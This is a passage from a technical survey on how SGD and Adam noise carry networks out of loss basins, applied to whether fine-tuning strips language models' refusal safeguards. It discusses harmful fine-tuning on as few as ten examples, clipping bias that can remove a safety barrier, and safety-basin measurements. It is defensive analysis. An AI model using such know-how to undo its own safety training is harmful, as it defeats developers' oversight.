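The same formula implies a limit on the learning rate, η = 2B/((n − 2)h), at which the power is zero and a higher barrier gives no further protection. Mori and colleagues trained a network with about 100,000 parameters to two different minima, then slowly raised the learning rate with minibatches of 8. The predicted limits were about 0.10 and 0.033, and the loss became unstable fairly close to them. Gradient descent without noise would have stayed stable up to 0.23 and 0.11.

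The derivation needs several conditions besides squared error:

- **Errors unrelated to derivatives.** In a small digit classifier, Mori and colleagues found that this assumption reproduced the main features of the noise throughout training.
- **A steady average of g² as far as the pass.** The individual derivatives have to change along the way, since otherwise the loss would be quadratic and there would be no pass. The average can therefore be only roughly constant.
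- **Gaussian noise and small steps.** The argument uses a continuous-time equation, so it leaves out both heavy-tailed jumps and the effects of a large learning rate.
- **A few fixed steep directions.** The formula for several parameters assumes that these directions do not rotate inside the basin and that training leaves along one of them.

Language models use cross-entropy, a loss that penalises assigning low probability to the correct answer. With cross-entropy, Mori and colleagues found that the noise variance was roughly proportional to the loss in the middle of training, though less clearly than with squared error. At very low losses, it was proportional to L² instead. If that held all the way to the pass, with σ² = κηL² for some constant κ, the exponent would be

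(2/κη) · (1/L₀ − 1/L₁)

This can never exceed 2/(κηL₀), however high the barrier is, so raising the barrier beyond a certain height would hardly lengthen the exit time. The L² pattern appeared only when the networks fitted nearly all their training examples, so it is more relevant to fine-tuning on a small dataset than to pretraining on web text.

### Noise along the way out of a basin

Two 2026 studies report state-dependent noise in language models. Yu and colleagues propose a noise condition in which the limit on each parameter's noise grows with the size of its gradient, and say their pretraining experiments support it. They also show that a limit that ignores the gradient can fail even in linear regression. Sahin and colleagues report that noise in LoRA fine-tuning grows in a way consistent with a limit that rises with distance from a reference point they choose at the start of training.

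Both conditions are upper limits, so noise of constant size would satisfy them too. They make state-dependent noise plausible in language models but do not show that it is proportional to the loss. The two descriptions also differ from the one for squared error at a pass, where the gradient is zero but the loss is high. Noise there would be weak if it followed the gradient and strong if it followed the loss. Noise that grows with distance from the starting point would be a particular problem for a developer who tests a safe model just before fine-tuning it, because the test would happen where the noise is smallest.

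Finding Gaussian noise at one set of parameters therefore does not establish that the exit time grows exponentially with the barrier's height. The developer also needs to know how the noise variance changes along the route out of the basin. Variance is much easier to measure than a tail. For Gaussian noise in one direction, 200 minibatches are enough to estimate it to within about 10 per cent. Choosing where to measure is harder, because in a model with billions of parameters nobody knows in advance which route training would take.

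With an upper limit σ_max² on the noise level in every direction and at every point of the basin, we would not need to know the route. If the noise is Gaussian and the steps are small, the exponent is then at least 2ΔL/σ_max². For the case in the table with L₁/L₀ = 10, this gives a factor of about 8,000, which is far below the true 10¹⁰ but errs on the safe side. Using the noise level at the minimum overestimates the factor, giving 10³⁹.

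## Gradient clipping, bounded data and adaptive optimisers

Most training code limits the rare large steps that an upper bound on the noise variance still allows. Gradient clipping shrinks any gradient whose norm exceeds a threshold c, and optimisers such as Adam rescale the gradient before using it. Either can make it impossible to leave a basin in one jump. How much longer training then stays in the basin depends on whether the maximum step size is fixed or shrinks with the learning rate.

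### Leaving a basin in several capped steps

Wang and colleagues study SGD that clips the whole update, η times the minibatch gradient, to a norm of at most b. Clipping leaves shorter updates unchanged and shrinks longer ones to length b. In one dimension, training then needs at least k = ⌈r/b⌉ steps (r/b rounded up) to cover the distance r from the minimum to the nearest edge.

Suppose the noise has a power-law tail with index α. A step that covers a sizeable part of the basin has a probability of order η^α. The gradient undoes such a jump within about 1/η steps, so the next one has to arrive in that window, which has a probability of order η^(α−1). An exit takes one large jump and k − 1 more in quick succession, so the mean exit time scales as

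η^(−(1 + k(α − 1)))

With k = 1 this is the unclipped law, η^(−α). For α = 1.5, halving the learning rate multiplies the exit time by 2.8 when k = 1 and by 5.7 when k = 3. A fixed cap therefore makes the exit time grow as a higher power of 1/η, but the growth is still polynomial.

Wang and colleagues tested caps of 0.5 (k = 2) and 0.28 (k = 3) in the one-dimensional landscape described earlier, with α = 1.2. The predicted powers are 1.4 and 1.6, compared with 1.2 without a cap, and the average exit times followed them closely. With the tighter cap and the smallest learning rate, some runs hit the 50-million-step limit, so that average is too low. The test is not very demanding, because neighbouring predictions differ by a factor of only 1.6 over a tenfold range of learning rates, and an average of 20 exit times has a standard error of about 22 per cent.

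The abrupt change in exit time that the theorem gives when r/b passes a whole number occurs only in the limit of small η. One example is a quadratic basin with curvature 1 and edges at a distance of 1 on both sides of the minimum, with α = 3 and η = 0.01. Without a cap, a jump large enough to leave the basin arrives about once in a million steps. If we ignore the ordinary jitter around the minimum, a cap of 0.6 raises the mean exit time to about 700 million steps, and a cap of 0.51 raises it to about 8 billion. Both caps give k = 2, but with the cap of 0.51, both jumps must be close to the cap and the second must follow almost immediately.

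In more than one dimension, ⌈r/b⌉ may overstate the number of jumps needed. Wang and Rhee define k as the smallest number of capped jumps that can take the parameters out of the basin when they follow gradient descent between jumps. This equals ⌈r/b⌉ if descent never moves the parameters farther from the minimum. In a curved valley, descent may carry them close to an edge on the way to the minimum, so fewer jumps are enough. A developer who knew only the basin width would then overestimate the exit time by a factor of at least η^(−(α−1)).

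### Why capped training avoids narrow basins

A cap lengthens the stay in wide basins much more than in narrow ones. If the cap b is larger than a basin's width, one jump is enough to leave it, while a basin three times as wide as b needs at least three jumps. As the learning rate falls, the ratio of the wide basin's exit time to the narrow one's grows without limit. Wang and colleagues prove that the fraction of time spent outside the basins that need the most jumps to leave (those with the largest k) tends to zero, provided that training can reach every basin from every other by the easiest exits. In their simulation with four minima, training with a cap of 0.5 spent almost no time at the two narrow ones.

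The proviso matters because a cap can also close off exit routes. Wang and colleagues describe a basin with edges 0.6 and 0.9 from its minimum. With b = 0.5, both edges are two jumps away, so training exits on both sides. With b = 0.4, the nearer edge still takes two jumps but the farther one takes three, so at small learning rates nearly every exit is on the near side. A cap also limits overshoot. In one dimension, the parameters can land at most kb from the minimum.

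Among basins with different values of k, capped heavy-tailed training ends up in the widest, even if another has lower loss or safer behaviour.

Wang and colleagues also tested the idea on image-recognition networks. The natural noise in these tasks was not heavy-tailed at the start of training, so they multiplied it by heavy-tailed random numbers. On CIFAR10, ordinary SGD reached a test accuracy of 74.4 per cent, and clipping alone made no difference. Adding heavy-tailed noise reduced accuracy to 40.5 per cent without clipping but raised it to about 75.8 per cent with clipping. Training with both also led to flatter minima, meaning that small random changes to the parameters altered the loss less. These results agree with the theory, but they did not record exits from basins, and they switched off the added noise for the last 5,000 steps.

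### A fixed threshold on the gradient

The theorem keeps b fixed while η shrinks. Ordinary clipping instead fixes the gradient threshold c, so the longest possible step is b = ηc. Halving the learning rate halves b and roughly doubles k. With c = 1 and η = 0.0003, training needs at least 3,334 steps to travel a distance of 1, so the picture of a few large jumps no longer applies.

Clipped gradients are bounded, so all their exponential moments are finite, and the theory of light-tailed noise can replace the theory of jumps. No theorem discussed here gives the exit time of SGD with a fixed clipping threshold c, so the derivation below is an inference from the method that Azizian and colleagues use for unclipped SGD.

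Consider one parameter with its minimum at 0 and an edge at r. Let g(x) be the clipped minibatch gradient at x, and suppose that its average m(x) is positive between 0 and r, so that the average step leads back to the minimum. At each x, let p(x) be the positive solution of

E exp(−p·g(x)) = 1

and let S(x) be the integral of p from 0 to x. One step changes x by −ηg, which changes S/η by about −p·g. By the choice of p, the average of exp(S/η) then stays the same from step to step. It is about 1 near the minimum and exp(S(r)/η) at the edge, so an excursion from the minimum reaches the edge with a probability of about exp(−S(r)/η). The mean exit time is therefore roughly

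exp(V_c/η), where V_c = ∫₀ʳ p(x) dx

For Gaussian noise without clipping, p is 2B·L′/s² and V_c is 2BΔL/s², the Kramers exponent. Clipping heavy-tailed noise thus restores a law that is exponential in 1/η, but the exponent depends on the whole distribution of the clipped gradient.

The earlier quadratic basin shows the size of the effect. Let the noise be symmetric with P(|ξ| > x) = x^(−3) for x above 1, and keep η = 0.01.

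| Threshold c | Longest step | k | Approximate steps to exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | unlimited | 1 | 1 million |
| 60 | 0.6 | 2 | 700 million |
| 10 | 0.1 | 10 | 3 × 10¹³ (exponential factor only) |

With c = 10, V_c is about 0.31, close to the value of 0.33 for Gaussian noise with the same variance as the unclipped noise. Training then leaves the basin mainly by ordinary climbing. With a very high threshold, the easiest way out is to take about r/(ηc) steps of the maximum length, each with a probability of about c^(−α), so the exponent is roughly (αr/ηc)·log c. When c reaches r/η, a single clipped step is just long enough to leave the basin. The exponent is then α·log(r/η), so the exponential law meets the polynomial law for a single jump.

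A developer can put a lower limit on V_c without knowing the tail. Any gradient between −c and c satisfies Hoeffding's inequality, which gives

V_c ≥ (2/c²) ∫₀ʳ m(x) dx

This is the Kramers exponent with c² in place of the noise variance. In the example with c = 10, it guarantees an exponential factor of only e, or about 2.7. Bernstein's inequality also uses the variance v of the clipped gradient:

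V_c ≥ ∫₀ʳ 2m / (v + ⅔m(c + m)) dx

With v = 2.8, this raises the guaranteed factor to about 1.3 million. That is still far below 3 × 10¹³, but the guarantee requires only averages and variances along the route.

Azizian and colleagues assume that the noise averages to zero, has some variance in every direction, varies smoothly with the parameters, and has tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. Clipped noise meets the tail condition in any number of dimensions, with c² as the limit on the variance. It fails the zero-average condition because clipping changes the average gradient, and the smoothness condition because clipping switches on abruptly at c. A slightly rounded clipping rule would avoid the smoothness problem. Their theorem also requires the slope of the loss to grow without limit far from the origin, but a clipped gradient cannot exceed c. That requirement matters for reaching the global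 minimum from anywhere, but should not affect exit from a bounded basin.

### The bias that clipping adds

Clipping changes the average gradient, which can be more dangerous than the noise. *Tight Long-Term Tail Decay of (Clipped) SGD in Non-Convex Optimization* (2026) defines the clipping bias as the average clipped gradient minus the true gradient. The bias is small if the noise is symmetric and c is well above the slope of the loss. In the example with c = 10, it reduces the slope by about 0.1 per cent.

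When gradient noise is skewed, clipping can introduce a bias large enough to remove a barrier. Suppose that at some point on the way out of a basin, 99 per cent of minibatches push the parameter outward with a gradient of size 1, and 1 per cent push it back with a gradient of size 200. The average push is back towards the basin with a size of about 1, so the loss rises in the outward direction. Clipping at 10 leaves the frequent gradients unchanged and shrinks the rare ones to 10. The average push is then outward with a size of 0.89, which is enough to carry the parameter out of the basin without a random fluctuation. This could happen if a small share of the training examples, such as examples of refusing dangerous requests, produced most of the slope that kept a model safe.

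The relevant barrier under clipping is therefore the integral of the average clipped gradient m(x), not the rise in loss ΔL. In one dimension, this integral is at most c·r, however steep the loss. In several dimensions, the average clipped gradient may not be the gradient of any function, and the quasi-potential then has to replace the barrier height.

### How a finite dataset cuts off the tail

When the training set is fixed, gradient noise at any given parameters is bounded even without clipping, because there are only finitely many possible minibatches. Oowada and Iiduka (2026), in *On the Convergence of Vanilla Adam under Heavy-Tailed Noise and Index Sampling*, point out that sampling from a fixed dataset therefore cannot produce infinite variance, even if sampling from the underlying population would. However, a larger dataset is likely to contain more extreme examples, so the constants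 in their convergence bounds can grow with dataset size.

Azizian and colleagues likewise show that minibatch noise from a fixed dataset satisfies their noise conditions under standard assumptions on the loss. Their exponential law then holds for small enough η, but the theorem does not specify how small. Comparing r with η times the largest possible minibatch gradient helps show which law to use. If the two are of similar size, a few steps are enough to leave the basin, and a power law may describe exits well. If r is hundreds of times larger, an exit takes hundreds of steps against the slope, and the exponential law describes exits better. The equation for p(x) still applies, with the unclipped gradient in place of g.

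Suppose the gradients of single examples follow a power law with a typical size of 1. The largest among N examples is then about N^(1/α). For a million examples, this is about 100 when α = 3 and about 10,000 when α = 1.5. With minibatches of one example and r = 1, one step can leave the basin only if η is at least 0.01 when α = 3 or 0.0001 when α = 1.5. Averaging over 256 examples divides the contribution of the extreme example by 256, which raises these minimum learning rates to about 2.6 and 0.026.

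Repeated passes over the same data also change the waiting time. If one example in the dataset has a gradient that can move the parameters from the minimum out of the basin in one step, training draws it about once per epoch, so the wait is about N/B steps regardless of the tail index. If there is no such example, no single example can cause a jump out of the basin, although several unusual examples in the same minibatch might. Estimating the wait from a tail index fitted to the gradients could wrongly give 50 epochs in both cases.

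In fine-tuning on a small dataset, computing every example's gradient near the minimum would show which case applies. Single-pass pretraining never repeats its most extreme examples, so the cutoff offers little reassurance, and the tail of the population the data came from is more informative.

### Adam and sign-based optimisers

Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter. One, m, averages recent gradients, and the other, v, averages their squares. Leaving out corrections that matter early in training, the parameter changes by −η·m/(√v + ε), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A very large gradient raises both averages, so the step stays bounded. Yu and colleagues prove that no coordinate can move by more than ηC in one step, where

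C = (1 − β₁) / √((1 − β₂)(1 − β₁²/β₂))

β₁ and β₂ are the fractions of m and v that Adam keeps at each step. The bound holds for any sequence of gradients, provided β₁² is smaller than β₂. With β₁ = 0.9, C is about 7.3 for β₂ = 0.999 and 1.2 for β₂ = 0.95. A coordinate reaches 7.3 only if its gradient grows by about 11 per cent at every step.

A single extreme gradient has a smaller immediate effect, but m spreads the effect over later steps. Suppose a coordinate has had almost no gradient for a long time and then receives one large value followed by zeros. With β₂ = 0.999, the coordinate moves by 3.2η at once and by about 32η in total, however large the value was. With β₂ = 0.95, the total is about 6η. When β₂ = 0.999, the large value also remains in v for hundreds of steps and makes later moves of that coordinate smaller, which hinders an exit that requires several large jumps in succession.

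Because the size of the gradient hardly matters in this case, Adam also amplifies small gradients on coordinates where the gradient is usually near zero, such as those for rare tokens. If a token's row of parameters has 4,096 coordinates and all of them behave this way, one appearance of the token can move the row by about 2,000η, which is a distance of 0.6 at η = 0.0003. With the same η, SGD with c = 1 could move all the parameters together by at most 0.0003 in a step.

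SignSGD applies sign descent to a running average of the gradient, so each parameter moves by exactly η. Lion uses a similar rule with two averages. Muon treats each weight matrix as a unit and sets all nonzero singular values of its update to 1. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches different directions. In *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, Yu and colleagues describe these operations as natural protection against heavy tails.

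These per-coordinate limits allow very long steps when a model has many parameters. With d parameters, the norm of an Adam update can reach ηC√d, and a SignSGD update has a norm of η√d at almost every step. For a billion parameters and η = 0.0003, the SignSGD norm is about 9.5. Muon takes shorter steps at the same η. Its update to a square matrix with 4,096 rows has a norm of 64η, compared with 4,096η for SignSGD.

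Euclidean distance is therefore a poor measure of basin width for these optimisers. A better measure is r∞, the smallest value such that training can leave the basin without changing any coordinate by more than r∞. Adam then takes at least r∞/(ηC) steps to leave. Since r∞ can be as small as r/√d, one step may be enough even when the Euclidean width r is large. That step would have to move nearly all the coordinates in a harmful combination of directions, which may be very unlikely, but the bound on the update does not rule it out.

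Clipping the gradient before passing it to Adam does not limit the step length to ηc, because Adam rescales the update afterwards. If clipping halved every gradient, it would also halve m and √v, and the update would stay almost the same. Clipping still stops one unusual minibatch from dominating the averages.

For SignSGD without a running average, the exit exponent has a simple form in one dimension. Let q(x) be the probability that the minibatch gradient has the wrong sign, so that the step leads outward. The equation for p gives

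p(x) = log((1 − q)/q)

Only the frequency of wrong signs matters, so a gradient a million times the usual size counts the same as any other. If that frequency, q, is below one half all the way to the edge, the exit time is exponential in 1/η even when the noise has infinite variance.

If q exceeds one half, the average step leads outward and the barrier disappears. Yu and colleagues prove in *Open Problem* that this can happen even when minibatch gradients are correct on average. For any probability below one half, they construct zero-mean noise that gives the right sign with only that probability, so the average sign step points the wrong way. As in the clipping example, frequent small gradients in one direction are balanced by rare large ones in the other. Yu and colleagues present the result as a warning about arbitrary noise, since larger minibatches and running averages can restore the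 correct direction.

### Convergence results are not exit times

Most theorems about heavy-tailed noise concern convergence, or how soon the gradient of the loss becomes small. For SignSGD, Lion and Muon, Yu and colleagues prove that the average gradient over T steps falls at least as fast as T^(−(p−1)/(3p−2)), where p is now a number between 1 and 2 for which the average of |ξ|^p is finite. No method can improve on that power of T under the same general conditions. At p = 2, the bound is T^(−1/4).

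In June 2026, Yu and colleagues asked whether AdamW, the version of Adam that most developers use for language models, can match this rate. The difficulty is that v averages squared gradients over many steps, so after an extreme gradient it can stay large enough to make Adam's steps tiny even where the loss is still steep. Yu and colleagues prove a matching rate only for a weighted average of the gradient, with β₁ = β₂, and the weights can be small in the steep places that Adam is slow to leave.

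Two later papers made partial progress, but neither establishes the rate that Yu and colleagues asked about. Pang (2026), in *The Convergence Behavior of Adam under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, proves convergence for a version of Adam that divides the whole update by one number instead of rescaling each coordinate. The guaranteed rate is slower than the best possible, even when the variance is finite. Oowada and Iiduka analyse Adam with a separate scale for each coordinate, but their theorem requires β₁ to shrink towards zero during training. Under the usual assumption that the gradient of the loss changes at a bounded rate, their theorem also excludes infinite variance.

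A convergence theorem for AdamW would still not establish how long the optimiser stays in a basin. The average gradient can be small even if the parameters move repeatedly between basins, because they may spend only a few hundred steps on the slopes during each move and millions of steps near the minima. Convergence theorems also apply to safe and unsafe minima alike. In simulations by Wang and colleagues, clipped training stayed near minima for long periods but still moved between wide basins.

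At small learning rates, Adam with fixed β₁ and β₂ seems likely to have an exit time exponential in 1/η. Its updates are bounded multiples of η, and its running averages adjust much faster than the parameters, which take on the order of 1/η steps to move appreciably. This scaling also requires the average update to point back towards the minimum throughout the basin, which heavy-tailed or skewed noise can prevent. None of the theorems above proves the scaling for Adam or gives its exponent.

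## Whether real training and fine-tuning runs cross barriers through noise

A barrier in the loss slows training down only if noise carries the parameters out of the basin. If the loss slopes down towards the dangerous region, the gradient takes the parameters there, and neither exit law applies. Experiments on small networks have looked directly for noise-driven crossings. In language models, the closest evidence comes from fine-tuning runs that destroy a model's safeguards.

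### Grokking as an escape from a trap

In grokking, or delayed generalisation, a network fits its training data early, does badly on new data for a long time, and then improves abruptly. Ersoy and Wiesner explain the long wait and sudden change as a noise-driven escape. They trapped a linear network using L2 regularisation, a penalty on the squared size of the parameters. The network could learn two features of the data, but the solution with both features disappeared above a penalty strength of about 0.36. They trained the network at 0.361, so that it learned only the stronger feature, then lowered the penalty to 0.32 and continued. The one-feature and two-feature solutions now both existed, with a rise in the loss between them, and the network took the 5,500 epochs mentioned earlier to find the second feature. A network that started with neither feature needed more than 10,000.

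Ersoy and Wiesner found a straight-line relationship between the logarithm of the escape time and B/η, using five learning rates with 50 runs at each. An exact power law in η, whether from drift or from jumps, would give an R² of about 0.91 on the same plot, compared with their 0.991, so the result favours climbing over the barrier. But they kept the minibatch size at 64 throughout, so they did not test the predicted dependence on B. They also measured time in epochs. Any process takes about ten times as many epochs when the learning rate falls tenfold, and this ordinary slowing steepens the line and inflates the inferred barrier.

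This adds to the earlier doubts about the inferred barrier of 0.15, which is about fifty times the 0.003 that Ersoy and Wiesner calculated from the landscape. The 0.003 is also doubtful, because their loss formula gives about 0.028 at the stated settings. The formula also gives the trapped state a penalised loss about 0.02 lower than the state with both features. If so, the network escaped to the solution with the higher penalised loss.

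Another of their runs used only 25 training examples, which reproduced the usual gap between training and test error. The stated minibatch size was again 64. Unless the program repeated examples within a minibatch, each minibatch contained the whole training set, so gradient noise could not have caused the escape after about 1,500 epochs.

Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, reaches a different conclusion about grokking in a one-layer transformer, a small version of the architecture behind language models. The network learned addition modulo 97 from 30 per cent of the possible sums. It memorised those sums in about 250 steps but generalised to the rest only after about 8,900. Weight decay shrinks every parameter by a fixed fraction at each step, and when Yang reduced it from 1.0 to 0.1, the delay grew to about 147,000 steps. The delay scaled roughly as the weight decay to the power −1.23.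 An exponential formula, in which weight decay lowers a barrier, fit much worse and underestimated the longest delay by a factor of 1.7. Yang concludes that the barrier had already disappeared and that the network drifted out of the memorising state.

Drift is a natural explanation for that pattern. At the learning rate Yang used, weight decay alone shrinks a parameter to about a third of its size in 1,000 steps when set to 1.0 and in 10,000 steps when set to 0.1. A deterministic process that depended on this shrinkage would take about ten times as long at 0.1 as at 1.0, and the measured delay was about sixteen times as long. Yang describes the power law as accurate to about 10 per cent everywhere, but it falls short by 26 per cent at a weight decay of 0.2 and by 16 per cent at 0.7.

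The evidence that the barrier had disappeared is indirect. Yang fitted a statistical model to the network's internal activations and showed that a symmetric state of that model became unstable within about 40 steps. This result applies to the fitted model's loss, not the network's. More importantly, Yang computed every gradient on the full training set, so these runs had no gradient noise. They show that grokking can happen without noise, but not what noise would have done in a run with minibatches.

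### Hopping between valleys early in training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, tested whether minibatch noise moves an ordinary classifier from one basin to another. They trained a network on handwritten digits, copied it at many points during training, and continued each copy with full-batch gradient descent, which has no minibatch noise and so takes the copy down into whichever basin the original occupied at that moment. To compare two endpoints, they measured the overlap between the sets of test images each misclassified. Comparing parameters would be misleading, because swapping two neurons changes the parameters without changing what the network computes.

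Copies from early in training ended in clearly different places, while copies from later points made nearly the same mistakes. Yang and colleagues call this change freezing. They repeated the experiment with learning rates from 0.002 to 0.1 and minibatches of 10 to 500, with 20 runs at each setting. Measured in model time, freezing came later when the ratio of learning rate to minibatch size, η/B, was larger. In most settings, it came by the time the network classified every training example correctly.

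This is the best evidence here that gradient noise moves real networks between basins, since noiseless descent would have stayed in one. But it is weak evidence for the exit laws. Early in training, the loss is still high, and a little noise can determine which valley a run enters without the run ever climbing out of a minimum. Two runs that end with networks making different mistakes may also have ended in the same connected valley.

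Yang and colleagues explain freezing with a two-parameter model in which one valley splits into two. As training proceeds, the barrier between the branches grows and both branches flatten, which also weakens the noise because the model ties noise to curvature. With stronger noise, the simulations froze later, as the networks did. However, the model assumes that the barrier grows. In the networks, they found barriers on paths between the final solutions, which does not establish how the lowest pass changed during training. If the explanation is right, a barrier argument can start only after freezing, and the barrier will also keep a network in an unsafe basin if it froze there.

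None of these studies reports an update that carried a network from one basin to another. In 2019, a reviewer of the exit-time paper by Nguyen and colleagues asked, "Do we observe these unusual jumps in practice?" Another reviewer answered that jumps are hard to call unusual if the heavy-tailed model is well motivated. That is an argument for the model, but it doesn't show that anyone has observed the jumps in practice.

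An abrupt change in test error doesn't prove a jump either. In Ersoy and Wiesner's main experiment, an epoch had eight steps, so a gradual crossing of 100 steps would last about 12 of the 5,500 epochs and look instantaneous on a plot. The copying method could show whether a single update crossed a barrier. A researcher would save the parameters before and after each unusually large update, run full-batch descent from both, and check whether the endpoints differ.

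### What a safety basin measures

Research on fine-tuning uses the word "basin" in another sense. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced the safety basin, a region around a chat model's parameters in which the model keeps refusing harmful requests. To map it, they draw a random direction and rescale it in each layer to the length of that layer's parameters. They then move the model along this direction by between −0.5 and 0.5 times its length. At each of about 20 points, they give the model 80 harmful requests and measure the attack success rate, which is the share it answers, using keywords to detect refusals.

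Peng and colleagues tested four open-weight models with seven or eight billion parameters. The attack success rate stayed about the same close to the original parameters, then rose almost like a step farther out. Scores on general-knowledge questions declined gradually. The VISAGE score, their one-number summary of a basin, is the average of 100 minus the attack success rate over all the perturbed models. LLaMA2-7B-chat scored 85.3.

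Fine-tuning on harmless data can lower the score. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models on 3,000 examples from Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions and answers. They chose the examples at random, by largest gradient, or by closeness to the median gradient.

| Model | Measure | Before | Median gradients | Random | Largest gradients |
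|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | VISAGE | 78.5 | 65.5 | 57.0 | 48.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Attack success (%) | 2.1 | 5.8 | 12.7 | 18.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | VISAGE | 67.7 | 59.3 | 52.8 | 48.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Attack success (%) | 3.2 | 4.9 | 9.8 | 15.1 |

These scores are comparable only within a study, because studies choose the range of perturbations differently. Bach and colleagues set it separately for each model, whereas *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) used the original range. The 2025 paper reports a score of 56.1 for its own method on a fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B, the highest of the four methods it compared.

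A large safety basin in this sense can still have an edge very close by. Chen and colleagues added independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 to every parameter of Qwen2.5-7B, and its average safety score stayed at 0.9 or above. Over seven billion parameters, this noise has a total length of about 250, but it is spread over all directions, and its component towards any one flat edge is typically only 0.003. If the safe region ended at a single flat edge, that edge could be just 0.004 away and the score could still be 0.9.

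Chen and colleagues prove a guarantee that matches this estimate. The noise-averaged safety score stays above one half for any parameter change shorter than about 0.004. Full fine-tuning moves the parameters much farther. At a learning rate of 0.00002, which Bach and colleagues used, Adam's first step can have a length of about 1.7, more than 400 times the guaranteed distance. When Chen and colleagues used an optimiser to search for the most damaging direction, every capability they tested collapsed at the smallest distance they tried. Tests with random perturbations therefore reveal little about r, the distance to the nearest edge, which the exit laws depend on.

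### Leaving a safety basin by ordinary descent

Researchers define a safety basin by the model's behaviour, not its loss, and behaviour can change sharply without a sharp rise in any loss. Suppose the probability of a refusal falls steadily from 0.9 to 0.1 as the parameters move. A model that always gives its most probable answer will switch from refusing to complying at one point along the way. Chen and colleagues found step-like edges when they scored each answer as right or wrong, but a smooth landscape when they used the probabilities of answers. They argue that thresholds do not fully explain the steps, because inside a basin the wording often changes while the answer stays correct. Even so, a step in behaviour does not show that there is a barrier in the training loss.

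Just inside the edge of a loss basin, gradient descent leads back to the minimum, but just inside the edge of a safety basin, it may not lead back into the safe region. Fine-tuning replaces the original training data and therefore changes the loss, so the aligned model is usually not a minimum of the new loss. If the new loss slopes downward out of the safe region, gradient descent follows that slope. The formal safety bounds require an energy gap, and a gap on the original loss doesn't guarantee one on the new loss.

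Peng and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B-chat on ten harmful examples for five epochs, which is at most 50 updates. The attack success rate on 520 requests rose from 0.2 to 85 per cent. For Vicuna-7B, another chat model, it rose from 2.5 to 89 per cent. With 100 harmful examples, LLaMA2's checkpoints moved farther from the start with each epoch until they were outside the basin. With 100 examples of safe answers added to the 100 harmful ones, LLaMA2's attack success rate stayed at about 0.2 per cent.

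Drift explains these results better than noise does. For noise to explain them, a rare event must have occurred within a few dozen updates in both models, but not when the data changed. Under drift, training on the harmful examples lowers the loss for compliance from the first step, while adding safe examples raises it and can reverse the slope before the model reaches the edge of the safe region. The mixed data may therefore produce a real loss barrier, and the exit laws could then become relevant.

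Harmless data can produce a milder slope in the same direction. In the experiments of Bach and colleagues, the examples with the largest gradients were mostly tasks with very short answers, which conflict with the longer answers a chat model usually gives. Training on them brought the model's output closer to that of the base model from before safety training. Bach and colleagues suggest that one large step could carry a model over a sharp edge where many small steps would not. But they also report that gradient clipping was not enough to prevent the damage, and infer that the choice of examples matters beyond the size of their gradients. Their inference is reasonable, but the clipping result does not rule out large steps as a cause, because they trained with AdamW, and clipping gradients before an Adam update hardly limits the update's length.

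*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) tracks the loss of safety as the amount of harmless fine-tuning data grows. With 100 examples, ordinary fine-tuning sharply reduced the safety of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Two defences largely prevented this: LoRA, which limits how the parameters can change, and an optimiser that seeks flat regions of the loss. With 5,000 examples, the flatness-seeking optimiser no longer kept the attack success rate low, and the rate under LoRA rose gradually as the data increased. A persistent slope in the loss would have this effect, because a defence that only slows the movement eventually fails. But a random walk would also spread over time, so the result only suggests a slope.

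Developers can add a penalty to the fine-tuning loss that pushes the model back towards the safe region. In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) take the difference between an aligned model and its unaligned base as the alignment direction and penalise any change perpendicular to it. In their default test, 100 of the 1,000 training examples were harmful. The penalty cut harmful answers from 17.6 to 4.0 per cent and left accuracy on the intended task at 84.3 per cent. They attribute the benefit to the shape of the safe region, which they found to be wide along the alignment direction and narrow along the direction of harmful fine-tuning. They support this by showing that the two directions are almost perpendicular in Llama-2-7B, but nearly any two directions are almost perpendicular in a space with billions of dimensions. The penalty therefore restrains almost every change, and much of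 its effect may come from keeping the model close to where it started.

### How to tell drift, climbing and jumping apart

How the exit time changes with the learning rate η and the minibatch size B should depend on whether the run exits by drift, climbing or jumping. During one unit of model time, SGD draws B/η examples, and each one moves the parameters by η/B times its gradient. For small steps, the exit time in model time therefore depends on the two settings only through the ratio B/η.

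| Route out | Exit time in model time | Effect of doubling B/η | Spread between repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | constant | none | small |
| Jumping | proportional to (B/η)^(α−1) | 4 times longer if α = 3 | about as large as the mean |
| Climbing | exponential in B/η | 22,000 times longer if the exponent was 10 | about as large as the mean |

A researcher would hold the data and the starting point fixed, vary B/η over a wide range, and plot the logarithm of the exit time against the logarithm of B/η. Drift gives a flat line, jumping gives a straight line with slope α − 1, and climbing gives a curve that bends upward. Doubling η and B together doesn't distinguish the three routes, since it leaves the exit time in model time unchanged for all of them. The learning rate has to stay constant during each run, because a decaying schedule mixes several values of B/η.

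The spread in learning times between runs is a useful second check, but it cannot replace the first. Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, trained small transformers on tasks that require several parts of a computation to work together, with 60 runs at each setting. Learning times varied by only 7 per cent on the easiest task, but on the hardest they were close to an exponential distribution, as waiting times for a rare event are. However, learning times can vary widely even without a barrier. Dong proves for a related task that a partly correct solution doesn't lower the loss at all, so the network searches a flat region of the loss until it happens on the right combination. Raising the learning rate in the small transformers did not give the net help in crossing barriers that a higher temperature would, although it did speed up learning in Dong's experiments with public language models.

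Most language models train with Adam, which changes how drift should depend on the minibatch size B. Where noise dominates a parameter's gradient, Adam divides the average gradient by a noise size that shrinks as 1/√B. Doubling the minibatch then makes drift up to 1.4 times faster, so the model would lose its safeguards sooner. Smaller noise slows both climbing and jumping over a barrier, so a model that loses its safeguards sooner with larger minibatches is very unlikely to be crossing a barrier through noise.

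None of the fine-tuning results above compares exit times across these settings. The comparison would take little compute for datasets of 10 or 100 examples, and a developer could remove the noise entirely by computing each gradient on the whole dataset. If the safeguards still fail after about the same model time as they did with noise, the gradient alone is enough to explain the loss of safety.

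## Which steps of the safety arguments survive heavy tails

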